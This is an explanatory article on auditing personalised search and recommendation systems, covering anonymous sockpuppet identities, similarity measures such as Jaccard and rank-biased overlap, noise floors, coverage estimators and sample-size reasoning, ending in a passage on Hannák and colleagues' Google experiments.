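# Auditing personalised search and recommendations with anonymous identities and repeated sampling

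## What an audit of search or recommendations measures

Search engines and recommender systems (the software that fills a feed on TikTok, YouTube or X) show different things to different people. To find out what such a system shows, researchers and journalists audit it from outside by giving it chosen inputs and recording its outputs. The results are easy to misread because each output is only what one visitor received at one moment.

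*Personally speaking* (Kamvar and Mayer, 2007), a post promoting Google's personalised search, reported that the query "dolphins" brought Sep Kamvar, a Google engineer and Miami Dolphins fan, information about his football team, while a colleague who was a marine biologist got more about the animal. Someone who typed the same word on a new laptop, and about whom Google had no history, would get some mixture of the two. An auditor has to decide which of these three results pages (a results page is everything a search engine returns for one query) to report as what Google shows for "dolphins".

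Personalisation here means any change in results caused by what the platform knows or infers about the user, including their location. Google uses the word more narrowly. Its *Some thoughts on personalization* (2011) counted the searcher's language, location and previous query as "context" and kept "personalization" for interests, past activity and social connections. Google's help pages still make roughly the same distinction. The definition affects how to read Google's claim, in *How Search works with your activity*, that most searches return the same results to anyone who searches the same query from the same location. That claim can be true even if people in Boston and Houston see different results for the same query.

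### Queries and feeds

Search is easier to audit than recommendations because the auditor controls the main input, the query. She can enter the same query from a thousand clean browsers and compare the results. A recommendation feed has no query, and what it shows depends mainly on the account's past activity. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) nevertheless treats both as recommender systems. Its definition, as quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023), is broad enough to include the ranking of search results.

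X has published much of its recommendation code, so outsiders can see how it builds a feed. Almost every step uses the user's own record. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that opening the "For You" timeline starts a search for about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and models of users' interests and interactions find others. Further models predict how the user will engage with each post, and filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe.

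Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, put this in a compact form. They treat the platform as an unknown function

$$\mathcal{A}: (S_i, H_{i,t-1}) \mapsto \text{a probability distribution over content}$$

where $S_i$ stands for the fixed signals that account $i$ gives off, such as a declared age, and $H_{i,t-1}$ for everything the platform has shown the account so far and every response the account made. For a search from a fresh browser, $H$ is empty and the auditor can draw from the same distribution again and again (as long as the platform itself holds still). On a feed, each draw changes $H$. Monday's recommendations shape Monday's clicks, which shape Tuesday's recommendations, and the auditor cannot go back to Monday and change one thing. She can only start another account and watch it take another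 path.

According to AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022), the Wall Street Journal ran hundreds of automated accounts on TikTok and reported in July 2021 that the feed drew them into "rabbit holes" of similar videos. Finnish researchers repeated the experiment that December and found no such effect. Each team may have been right about the accounts it ran.

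In *Black-box Audit of YouTube's Video Recommendation*, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues compared search and recommendations within the same accounts. In March 2021 they ran bots on five conspiracy topics, ten times each. A bot watched videos promoting the conspiracy theory, ran a set of searches after every two videos, and saved both the search results and the recommendations. The watch history shifted the recommendations towards misinformation, more on some topics than others, but did not create a misinformation bubble in the search results. The study covered only five topics and its bots only watched and searched, so I would not generalise the result to all of YouTube. It does show that YouTube is too large to audit as a single system. Meßmer and Degeling make this point about platforms generally: each runs many algorithms, and you can learn little about the home page from an audit of the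 search box.

### How a platform tells visitors apart

A platform has several kinds of signal to go on:

- A login ties together what a person does on any machine. Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services* lists age, gender, home and work addresses, likes, activity on Google's sites and data from linked outside services among the things it can use. Since January 2026, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*, paying subscribers can also opt in to connect Gmail and Google Photos to its AI search mode.
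- A cookie, a small file that a site leaves in the browser, lets the site recognise a returning browser without knowing whose it is.
- The IP address, the network address from which a request arrives, gives away an approximate location.
- Language comes through in the query and in the browser's settings.
- The browser and device affect which results suit the screen. Their particular combination of settings can also identify a returning visitor, a technique that Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, describe under its usual name, browser fingerprinting.

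A query can also affect the results of the next one in the same session, which Hannák and colleagues call the carry-over effect. They add that Google and Microsoft can track people on other companies' sites through their advertising networks, and could in theory use this data to personalise search.

A sockpuppet is an artificial user that an auditor runs. An anonymous identity is a sockpuppet that gives the site as few signals for personalisation as possible. It has no login, no stored history, and an address that does not lead back to the auditor. Some auditors use Tor, a network that hides the user's address from the site. An anonymous identity cannot avoid giving the site some signals, because every request comes from some address, in some language, on some device.

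Signing out used to be enough to escape most of this on Google. Google (2004) announced the first version of personalised search in March of that year as an experiment. Users selected their own interests and used a slider to set how strongly those interests affected the results. The version that Google (2005) introduced fifteen months later learned from past searches and required an account. Google merged personalised search into its main search engine later in 2005. In 2007, Kamvar and Mayer still told people who disliked personalised results to sign out.

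Signing out stopped preventing personalisation in December 2009, when Google began to personalise results for everyone unless they opted out. eWeek's *Google opens personalized results to all* reported that Google now used up to 180 days of queries and clicks linked to a cookie in the signed-out user's browser. A researcher who only signed out could therefore carry six months of her own searches into the experiment. Search Engine Land's *Google Now Personalizes Everyone’s Search Results* pointed out that signed-in users could inspect and edit their history, but signed-out users could not see theirs. Search Engine Land also asked Google what share of queries it personalised, and what share of the links on a personalised page it changed. Google would not give any figures, so outsiders had to measure them.

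Google now offers a partial substitute. According to its help page on differing results, a note at the foot of the results page may tell users whether their results are personalised, and a "Try without" link shows the results without personalisation. Google defines personalisation narrowly, so location, language and device still affect that version. Users can also see only how their own results changed, not how other people's did.

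### What "the average user sees" can mean

"What the average user sees" can mean three things. It can mean the page that the platform serves to a default user, a visitor about whom it has no history. It can mean the population average of some quantity measured on the page, with each kind of user weighted by its share of all users. Or it can mean the most common page, which more users receive than any other.

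These can all differ. Suppose the users who search for "dolphins" fall into three groups (the numbers are invented), and the auditor counts how many of the ten results are about football.

| Group | Share of users | Football results out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Football fans | 45% | 9 |
| Animal lovers | 35% | 1 |
| Visitors with no history | 20% | 4 |

The default user sees 4 football results, the most common page has 9, and the population average is 0.45 × 9 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 4 = 5.2, which matches no user's page. An auditor could report every observation accurately and still publish any of these three numbers as the typical result.

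More generally, let group $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of users and see an amount $m_k$ of whatever the auditor is counting, and let $m_0$ be the amount on the default page. The population average is $\sum_k w_k m_k$, and since the shares add up to one, it differs from the default page by

$$\sum_k w_k (m_k - m_0).$$

In the example, the gap is 0.45 × 5 − 0.35 × 3 = 1.2. It closes if the platform does not personalise the query, or if the shifts in different directions happen to cancel. Collecting more anonymous samples does not close it. A thousand queries from anonymous identities would give a very precise estimate of the 4, but the auditor could not use them to estimate the 1.2, which depends on the shares and on what the other groups see.

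Which page is most common depends on how strictly one counts two pages as the same. If every fan's page differs from every other fan's by at least one link, and the same is true of the animal lovers' pages, then the most common exact page is the default one, although only a fifth of users see it. The default page is better defined, but there is one for each combination of place, language and device.

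The default page is suited to comparing dates, queries or search engines, because the auditor can hold the visitor constant. Estimating exposure, such as how much misinformation a platform's users encounter, requires the population average. I think the default user is a much less useful idea for feeds, because an account stops being a default user as soon as it starts watching and clicking.

### Ways to run an audit

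The word "audit" comes from field experiments on discrimination. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed these tests for racial discrimination in housing, and later researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under names that suggested different races. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying the method to internet platforms. It argued that one person's trial and error would not be enough, because a personalised system may treat other people differently. It set out five designs for such audits.

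In a code audit, researchers read the platform's software. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that this would reveal much, even with full disclosure, because what an algorithm does depends on the data that goes into it. Bekavac and Mayer's reading of X's code supports this doubt to a fair extent. They found 13 points at which the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. Code audits are also rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code.

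A scraping audit sends repeated automated requests to the platform and stores the responses, without imitating any particular kind of user. In a sockpuppet audit, the auditor gives artificial users different attributes or histories and compares what they receive, so she can attribute a difference to what she varied. The two methods overlap in practice, and repeated queries from anonymous identities are a borderline case. Most audits of political search results use simulated users, according to *Search engines in polarized media environment* (2025), an audit of Google and Bing before the 2024 US election.

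The two remaining designs rely on real people. In what Sandvig and colleagues call a noninvasive user audit, volunteers answer questions about their ordinary use of the platform or share their searches and results. In a crowdsourced audit, recruited testers carry out tasks that the researchers set, such as running a fixed list of queries and saving the pages. Sandvig and colleagues thought crowdsourcing was the most promising of the five designs, partly because a paid human was less likely than a script to violate American computer-crime law. Participants' own histories make the pages they see realistic, but also make it hard to separate the causes of what appears on them. Morosini and colleagues note that auditors can neither fully observe nor control what participants did before the study. A sample of volunteers yields the population average only if it resembles the population or the auditor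 knows enough to reweight it.

The platforms hold that knowledge. Since the five designs were set out, access to a platform's own data has become another way to get it. The DSA gives vetted researchers a right to non-public data from services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, if they need the data to assess systemic risks. Platforms can also run experiments that outsiders can't. AlgorithmWatch describes a randomised test on several million users, published by Twitter in 2021, which found that the timeline algorithm favoured content from right-wing parties in six of the seven countries studied. AlgorithmWatch also says that few platforms are credible enough for people to take such results seriously.

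In the notation of the dolphins example, scraping and anonymous identities estimate $m_0$. A sockpuppet with a history estimates the $m_k$ of the group it imitates, if the imitation is good. Recruited users supply a sample of the $m_k$. The platform holds the best record of the $w_k$.

### Differences that are not personalisation

Two visitors can see different results even when the platform treats them alike. Search engines constantly add new material to their indexes, and Google's help page says time is possibly one of the biggest reasons results vary between people, since even searches a few minutes apart can return different results. An older study, Kim and Carvalho's *An Analysis of Time-instability in Web Search Results*, found that the top ten results changed within ten days for about 90% of queries on Google, Bing and Yahoo.

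Differences between data centres are another cause. A large search engine answers queries from many data centres, and Hannák and colleagues saw different centres return different results for the same query, probably because their copies of the index did not quite match. Google says that improvements to its ranking also take time to reach every centre. Two auditors searching in the same city at the same second may therefore get different results if different centres handle their requests.

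Platforms also run A/B tests, in which they show some visitors altered results to see whether they click more. These tests can mislead an auditor who repeats a query from a single identity. Platforms often assign visitors to a test by cookie, so an identity assigned to the altered version keeps getting it as long as it keeps its cookie. Its results are then consistent but unusual. Using fresh identities guards against this better than repeating the query more times. Search results may also vary at random, which is one reason auditors of political search run many simulated users at once.

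Hannák and colleagues also listed location as a source of noise because they wanted to isolate other influences. Under the definition used here, location counts as personalisation.

The audit's question again determines how to treat the remaining causes. An auditor who wants to know how much a platform personalises has to subtract them, typically by running two identical identities side by side and measuring how much their results still differ (the noise floor). An auditor who wants to know what users see should leave them in, because real users are also served by different data centres and included in the platform's experiments.

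## How to judge whether repeated samples are stable

Auditors measure how much results differ between two identical identities by scoring how similar their results pages are. They mostly use the Jaccard index, Kendall's tau or rank-biased overlap, which can give very different scores for the same pair of pages.

### Comparing two pages

The Jaccard index is the number of items two lists share, divided by the number of different items in both together:

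$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two top-ten lists that share eight results contain twelve different results between them, so their Jaccard index is 8/12, or 0.67, which looks like a bigger change than two replaced results. Replacing just one result lowers the index to 9/11, or 0.82. For lists of equal length, the share of each list that also appears in the other is $2J/(1+J)$, where $J$ is the Jaccard index. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022), which compared searches by real users, reports a mean Jaccard index of 0.58 between pairs of users, which still meant that they shared roughly six of eight results.

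The election study compared domains, such as nytimes.com, rather than full addresses, so two users who got different articles from the same newspaper counted as seeing the same result. Comparing full addresses usually gives lower agreement on the same results pages. An auditor who wants to know which outlets a search engine favours should compare domains, but one who cares about what the articles say needs the full addresses.

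The Jaccard index does not depend on order. To see how much this matters, take three invented pages, with a letter for each result:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j |
| Page B | a | c | b | d | e | f | g | h | k | l |
| Page C | k | l | a | c | b | d | e | f | g | h |

B and C each share eight results with A, so both have a Jaccard index of 0.67 with it. But B's two new results are at the bottom of the page, where few people look, while C's are at the top.

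Kendall's tau measures order. Take every pair of results that both lists contain, and count the pairs that the lists put in the same order ($N_s$) and in opposite orders ($N_o$). With $n$ shared results,

$$\tau=\frac{N_s-N_o}{n(n-1)/2}$$

so tau is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order. Eight shared results form 28 pairs. Between A and B only the pair b and c has changed places, which gives (27 − 1)/28 = 0.93. The result for A and C is also 0.93, because the two new results at the top of C do not enter the calculation. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, note that tau and its relatives cannot compare lists that have only some items in common. Auditors get round this by dropping the unshared results, but then two pages with only two results in common, in the same order, score a perfect 1.

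Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, proposed rank-biased overlap for this kind of comparison. Let $A_d$ be the share of the first $d$ results that the two lists have in common. Rank-biased overlap is a weighted average of this agreement over all depths:

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, is the probability that a reader who has looked at one result goes on to the next. The reader looks at $1/(1-p)$ results on average, which is ten for $p=0.9$ and two for $p=0.5$. For A and B, the agreement is 1 at depth one, 1/2 at depth two, 1 from depth three to eight, 8/9 at depth nine and 8/10 at depth ten. For A and C, it is 0 at the first two depths and 1/3 at the third, then rises slowly to 8/10 at depth ten.

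The sum is infinite but each page shows only ten results, so the auditor has to make an assumption about agreement at later ranks. The usual point estimate assumes that agreement stays at its value at the last visible rank, which is 0.8 here. The table uses that estimate, and its last column compares A with the same ten results in reverse order.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | A and A reversed |
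|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Kendall's tau (shared results) | 0.93 | 0.93 | −1.00 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Reversing the order of a page's results gives the highest possible Jaccard index with the original but the lowest possible tau. Changing $p$ from 0.9 to 0.5 doesn't change the agreement between A and B, but it reduces the agreement between A and C from 0.56 to 0.11. An auditor who picks $p$ after seeing the data can therefore choose how different C looks. Click-through rates provide a basis for choosing $p$ that doesn't depend on the audit's own data. The 2020 election study matched its rank weights to click-through rates, and *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), an audit of YouTube, cites an earlier audit that estimated $p$ from clicks on Google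 results.

Published scores also depend on how the study treats the unseen results. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) provides software that returns a lower and an upper score. The lower is the score if no further results match, and the upper is the score if further matches appear as early as possible. At $p=0.9$ this gives 0.76 to 0.94 for A and B, and 0.44 to 0.63 for A and C. Other studies, such as *Don't Measure Once* (2026) on AI search, stop the sum at the end of the list. Two identical top-ten lists then score only 0.65 at $p=0.9$, so whether 0.6 is a poor match depends on which method the study used.

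Results shown side by side, such as a row of news stories, may have no clear order. Corsi and Urbano derive versions of rank-biased overlap that handle such ties, and warn that breaking ties by an arbitrary label, for instance alphabetically, makes lists look more alike than they are.

### The noise floor

None of these numbers can separate personalisation from the other causes of difference. For that, the auditor measures the noise floor with a control pair, two identically configured identities that make the same request at the same time. If $D$ is any measure of difference, such as one minus the Jaccard index, then the estimate of personalisation is

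$$P = D(\text{test},\text{control}) - D(\text{control},\text{control}')$$

Suppose the test identity shares eight of ten results with the control, a difference of 0.33, and the control shares nine of ten with its twin, a difference of 0.18. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives an estimate of 0.15, less than half the 0.33 that the auditor would have reported without the twin.

The noise floor depends on the measure. When Hannák and colleagues ran two identical browsers on Google, the average Jaccard index was 0.998 but the average tau was 0.88, so almost all of the noise was in the order of the results. An auditor who took her noise floor from the Jaccard index and then compared test pages by tau would have mistaken this noise for personalisation.

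An audit that compares two locations has two control pairs, and one may be noisier than the other. Jung, Juneja and Mitra (2024), in *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions*, compared YouTube search in the United States and South Africa, with a pair of twin bots in each city. They computed the Jaccard index within each pair, took the lower value as the baseline, and subtracted the Jaccard index between the cities from it. If the twins score 0.90 in one city and 0.82 in the other, and pages from the two cities score 0.67 against each other, the location effect is 0.82 − 0.67 = 0.15. Averaging the two baselines would give 0.19.

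Using the noisier pair as the baseline makes a false effect less likely, but it can produce slightly negative values. In a check with two sets of bots, all in Cape Town, Jung and colleagues got −0.02, which they correctly read as no effect. This baseline also makes real effects harder to detect, so it favours an auditor who hopes to show that location makes no difference. She should use the average baseline, or report both.

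The size of the effect is also easy to misread, because a difference in Jaccard indices is not the share of results that differ. In another check, Jung and colleagues obtained a difference of 0.18 between Seattle and Cape Town and took it to mean that 18% of the results differed. If the twins had matched perfectly, a drop of 0.18 would mean that about 10% of each page differed.

Subtracting the noise helps little when the noise is large. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021) reports that, under Amazon's "featured" ordering, the results for a control account and its twin had a Jaccard index below 0.8, which was too little agreement to separate personalisation from noise.

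A single control pair is also a weak basis for a claim about any one query. Even if the platform treats the test identity and both controls alike, the test identity will be the odd one out in about a third of the cases where one of the three gets different results from the other two. More queries help, unless one of the three browsers is in an A/B test for the whole session, because that browser will then be the odd one out repeatedly.

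An audit is better with several identities on each side. With five test identities and five controls, the auditor can compute the average difference between the groups minus the average difference within them, then shuffle the ten labels and compute it again. There are 252 ways to assign the labels. If few of them give a result as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation. This works only if all of an identity's pages get the same label in each shuffle.

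The noise floor also sets the standard for stability. Repeated samples are stable when they agree with one another about as well as control pairs do. The pages do not have to be identical, since a search engine's results can differ even within a control pair.

### When another page adds nothing new

An estimate has converged when further samples no longer change it by more than a stated margin. An auditor who wants a list of every link that a default user could receive for a query usually has to sample for much longer than one who wants an average, such as the share of results from news sites.

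For the list, a natural start is to plot the number of different links found against the number of pages collected. The curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens. Its shape depends on the order in which the pages arrived, so it is better to average over many random orders. *A census-based estimate of Earth's bacterial and archaeal diversity* handled the same problem with microbes by choosing $N$ of its 492 studies at random, counting the different organisms in them, and averaging 100 such draws for each $N$.

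Judging by eye whether a curve has flattened is unreliable. A better method comes from ecologists, who rarely catch every species at a site and estimate what they missed from the species they caught only once or twice. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the idea while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. An audit can use the same method by treating each link as a species and each results page as a trap.

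Let $T$ be the number of pages, $Q_1$ the number of links that appear on exactly one page, and $Q_2$ the number that appear on exactly two. If a given page had arrived last, it would have added only the links that appear on no other page. That is $Q_1/T$ links per page on average, so the next page should add about as many.

Coverage is the share of result positions, on pages of this kind, that go to links already in the sample. With $U$ results in total over all pages, the simple Good–Turing estimate is $1-Q_1/U$. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, give a refined version:

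$$\hat C = 1-\frac{Q_1}{U}\cdot\frac{(T-1)Q_1}{(T-1)Q_1+2Q_2}$$

Coverage and the curve contain the same information. *On species richness and rarefaction* shows that, for animals caught one at a time, coverage is one minus the rise at the last step of the averaged curve. For pages of ten results, coverage is one minus a tenth of that rise.

The number of links still missing takes one more assumption. A link that has appeared on one page has an estimated chance of about $2Q_2/((T-1)Q_1)$ of appearing on any given page. Links that have never appeared should on average be no more common than that. Dividing the expected number of new links per page, $Q_1/T$, by this chance gives the smallest number of missing links that fits the data. Adding the links already found, $S_{\text{obs}}$, gives an estimate that ecologists know as Chao2:

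$$\hat S = S_{\text{obs}}+\frac{T-1}{T}\cdot\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}$$

Suppose 40 identities collect one page each, and the 400 results contain 31 different links, of which 8 appear once and 4 appear twice. The next page should add 8/40 = 0.2 new links, or one new link for every five pages. Coverage is 98%, but the estimated number of links is 31 + 7.8 = 38.8, so about a fifth of the links that could appear are still missing. Coverage is high despite this because the missing links are rare. The sample is large enough to measure what typically fills the page, but not to show that a certain site never appears.

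*Sufficient sampling for asymptotic minimum species richness estimators* (Chao, Colwell and colleagues, 2009) gives a way to calculate how much more sampling such a target needs. In this example, it would take about 28 more pages to find 90% of the estimated links, 55 to find 95%, and 179 to find them all. The paper's stopping rule for a complete list is to continue until every species found has turned up at least twice. In the seven biological data sets it examined, finding every estimated species would have taken additional sampling of between 1.05 and 10.67 times the original effort, while finding 90% would have taken at most 1.10 times.

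These formulas treat each page as one sample. The ten results on a page are not independent draws, because they compete for ten positions and a link normally appears only once. The estimates of the missing links do not require independence within a page, because they use only the expected values of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, which require only that each link's appearances be independent from one page to the next. Treating the 400 results as separate draws would give nearly the same coverage, but would make it appear to rest on ten times as many independent samples as it does. Several pages from one identity are not independent either, so the auditor should merge them and count a link once for each identity that received it.

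The estimate can be too low or too high. It is a lower bound, and *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) found that simple estimators of this type fall short when the sample is small and some species are much rarer than others. Errors can raise the estimate because they tend to look like rare species. Schmitz and Rahmann describe how geneticists often delete sequences that occur only once because they are probably misreadings. In an audit, the same link with a different tracking code at the end of its address will count as a new link each time, so the curve never flattens, even if the pages are identical. The auditor should therefore remove the tracking codes before counting.

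### How many observations there really are

For an average, such as the share of results from news sites, the auditor needs to know how precise her estimate is. This depends much less on the number of queries than one might expect. Queries from the same address tend to return similar pages, because they come from the same place and often reach the same data centre. If $n$ queries come in equal groups of $m$ per address, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two queries from the same address, then they carry as much information as

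$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent queries. With 100 queries from 5 addresses, $m$ is 20. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the effective sample is 100/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 9.5. An auditor who finds a source on half of the pages and treats the queries as independent will report 50%, give or take 10 percentage points. The honest margin is about 32 points.

More queries from the same five addresses do almost nothing:

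| Queries | Addresses | Queries per address | Effective sample (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 20 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 200 | 9.95 |
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 33 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Five addresses can never give her more than the equivalent of 5/0.5 = 10 independent queries, however many she sends. She can estimate $\rho$ from a small pilot as the share of the total variance that lies between addresses. If $\rho$ is 0.05, the original 100 queries are equivalent to about 51 independent ones, and having only five addresses is less of a problem. The formula also applies to queries from the same account or browser session.

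Published audits do not always allow for dependence between observations from the same account. KInIT's *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), a manual from a Slovak research institute, describes an audit of TikTok advertising that used eight accounts. For each type of advert, the audit calculated the share that matched an account's interests, then subtracted the share on the same topic shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. This baseline serves a similar purpose to the noise floor. But the manual tests the difference with a z-test of proportions, which in its standard form treats every advert as an independent observation. Adverts shown to one account depend on the same profile and history, so the test probably understates the uncertainty.

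Small samples also make real differences hard to detect. For brand recommendations by language models, *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) puts the chance of detecting even a large difference at no more than 23% with five runs per condition.

One simple way to check precision without knowing $\rho$ is to split the identities at random into two halves, compute the estimate in each, and repeat this many times. The typical gap between halves is about twice the standard error of the full sample, because each half is smaller and both halves vary. If the halves typically differ by 4 points, the standard error is about 2 points. The method also works for results with no simple formula for precision, such as which page is most common.

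The other method is the bootstrap. If the audit used 60 identities, the auditor draws 60 from them at random with replacement, so some occur more than once and others not at all. She keeps all the pages of each identity drawn, recomputes the estimate, and repeats the whole process a few thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of these estimates is a 95% confidence interval.

Both methods go wrong if the auditor splits or redraws single pages instead of identities, because pages from one unusual identity then end up in both halves and make them agree. Where several identities use one address, she should draw addresses. The bootstrap also underestimates variance with too few units. With five addresses, its estimate is on average a fifth too small. It does not suit the count of different links, because each redraw leaves out about a third of the identities and any links that only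 they received.

### Within a round and across days

All of this assumes that the platform does not change while the auditor samples it. That is roughly true within one round, in which every identity makes its request at nearly the same time, but Kim and Carvalho found that it is much less true over days.

A set of pages can be stable within a round but unstable across days. If pages from the same round have an average Jaccard index of 0.9, and pages from rounds a week apart have 0.6, the difference of 0.3 is the change over the week. This is the noise-floor calculation with time in place of the test condition. Pooling the rounds before comparing pages would hide this change. The auditor would see only moderate agreement and a curve of new links that keeps rising, and she might add more identities, which would not help.

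How she should spread her queries depends on what she wants to describe. Suppose the share of results from news sites differs between identities on the same day with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the daily average moves from day to day with a standard deviation of 8 points. A hundred independent identities on one day give that day's average with a standard error of 1.5 points. As an estimate of the average over a longer period, the same data have a standard error of

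$$\sqrt{8^2+\frac{15^2}{100}}\approx 8.1$$

points. Ten identities on each of ten days also make a hundred queries. If the days vary independently, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{8^2}{10}+\frac{15^2}{100}}\approx 2.9$$

Results from neighbouring days are usually alike, so repeated rounds add less information than the same number of independent samples would. Spacing the rounds out helps, but over longer periods the platform may change. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran earlier audits after three years and reports that the situation had changed significantly.

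### Stable and wrong

A stable estimate can still be far from what users see. Suppose a platform uses what it has learned about users to show a source to 60% of them when they search for a topic, but never shows it to default users. An auditor sends 500 queries from 500 independent anonymous identities and finds the source on none of the pages.

If the true rate for such identities were $q$, the chance of 500 misses in a row would be $(1-q)^{500}$. This falls to 5% when $q$ is about 0.6%, which is the upper 95% bound. For any $n$ independent misses, the bound is close to $3/n$. The auditor can report 0% for these identities, with an upper bound of 0.6%, while the population average is 60%.

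She would not detect the problem with any of the checks above. The random halves agree exactly, and the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0% because resampling zeros produces only zeros. More rounds would produce the same result. The $3/n$ bound is better than the bootstrap here, but it also applies only to default users, and it requires the queries to be independent. If the 500 queries had come from 5 addresses with a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size would be about 10 and the bound would be roughly 26%.

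In general, let $M$ be the population average, $m_0$ the average for default users, and $\sigma^2$ the variance between pages from default users. The expected squared error of the anonymous estimate is

$$(m_0-M)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

Taking more samples reduces only the second term, the sampling error. The first term is the squared bias, and the bias in the example is 60 points.

The anonymous estimate does equal the population average, apart from sampling error, under these assumptions:

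- What the platform knows about its users' histories and interests does not shift the quantity on average. In the notation of the dolphins example, $\sum_k w_k(m_k-m_0)=0$. This can hold for one quantity and fail for another on the same pages. Users' histories might change how many results are about football without changing how many come from Wikipedia.
- The addresses, languages and devices match those of the users, or the auditor weights her results so that they do.
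- The queries are the ones users type, in the proportions in which they type them.
- The requests arrive at the times when users search.
- The platform gives the auditor's software the pages it would give a human newcomer, and any pages that fail to load are not special in a way that affects the estimate.

An auditor can work towards the middle three with outside data on who searches for what, and when, but cannot test the first with anonymous queries alone.

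An auditor who knows what share of users get default pages can estimate a range for how many users see a source. For example, if 40% of users get default pages and none of those pages contains the source, anywhere from none to all of the other 60% might see it. The share of all users who see it is therefore between 0% and 60%. To narrow that range, the auditor needs data from identities with a history or from real users.

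### A stopping rule to write down in advance

An auditor who checks her results after every batch and stops as soon as they look stable will sometimes stop too early, because the interval around her estimate is narrowest when the pages collected so far happen to be unusually alike. She can avoid much of this problem by using a pilot to set the size of the rounds in advance, then leaving the pilot data out of the estimate.

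The length of the study should not depend on the results. If the question is about a four-week period, the auditor has to sample for all four weeks, even if the results from the first few days agree.

The margins in the following rule are examples, and a different question may need others. An auditor could write it down before the first query:

1. The audit estimates the average share of top-ten results that come from news sites, for one named query, for default users on desktop computers in Germany, over 28 stated days. Two results are the same if their addresses match once tracking codes are gone.
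2. Every identity is new, has its own address, and makes one request. All requests in a round go out within 15 minutes. One identity in ten has an identically configured twin, and the audit reports how much the twins differ.
3. The pilot starts with 40 identities and adds 20 at a time. It ends when two conditions hold after two additions in a row. The 95% bootstrap interval, redrawing addresses, must reach no more than 5 points either side of the estimate, and $Q_1/T$ must be below 0.2, so that five more pages would bring less than one new link.
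4. The number of identities at the end of the pilot becomes the size of every round. If the pilot reaches 200 without meeting the conditions, the audit goes ahead with 200 and reports that the pilot did not converge.
5. There is one round a day for 28 days, at a random hour, with addresses drawn afresh from a large pool. The audit reports each day's average as well as the average of all the days, and it computes the interval for the whole period by redrawing whole rounds.
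6. If no page in a round contains a news site, the auditor reports an upper bound of $3/n$ for the share of pages that contain one, with $n$ the number of independent addresses in that round, in place of a bootstrap interval.
7. The published figure carries the label "default users in Germany". The auditor calls it an average for all users only if she also has data on what users with a history see, and on how many of them there are.

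## Controlled experiments on what changes search results

In a controlled experiment, an auditor's identities differ in only one respect, such as their location. Hannák and colleagues ran a series of such experiments in a study that later researchers have used as their starting point. The 2013 version covered Google, and the 2017 version added Bing and DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to personalise results. All the data come from autumn 2012 and spring 2013.

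### Six precautions against noise

The researchers first had to stop their own queries from affecting one another. When they searched from Boston for "hawaii" and immediately afterwards for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, Google listed the chain's shops in Hawaii as well as the one in Boston. To see how long this carry-over effect lasted, they ran pairs of browsers. One searched for a first term, waited, and searched for a second, while the other searched only for the second. When the terms were "test" and "touring" and the wait was under ten minutes, the two pages for "touring" shared about seven of ten results, because Google had added pages about the Turing test. After ten minutes the effect disappeared. It occurred with and without a Google account, but the researchers did not find it on Bing or DuckDuckGo.

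In the main experiments they took six precautions:

1. They used the ordinary search page, because the interfaces that search engines offer to programmers (APIs) sometimes return different results.
2. All accounts in an experiment entered the same query at the same time, so that changes to the index affected them equally.
3. All queries went to one fixed server address, which ruled out differences between data centres.
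4. Each account waited 11 minutes between queries.
5. Except in tests of location, all queries came from the same small block of IP addresses.
6. Each experiment included an extra account, set up exactly like one of the others.

The extra account and its twin are a control pair, which shows how much noise remained despite the other precautions. In the gender experiment, for instance, the researchers compared a control pair of two female accounts with a male account and one with the gender "other".

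Each account entered 120 queries a day for 30 days. Most came from Google's list of popular searches for 2011, and ten came from WebMD, a health site. The 11-minute wait between queries limited how many each account could enter in a day, since 120 queries took 22 hours.

### What mattered in 2012 and 2013

Only two features of the artificial accounts changed results on Google or Bing by more than the noise, and one of them was being logged in. On Google, a logged-in account got the same links as a browser that cleared its cookies after every request, but in a slightly different order. On Bing, the links also differed.

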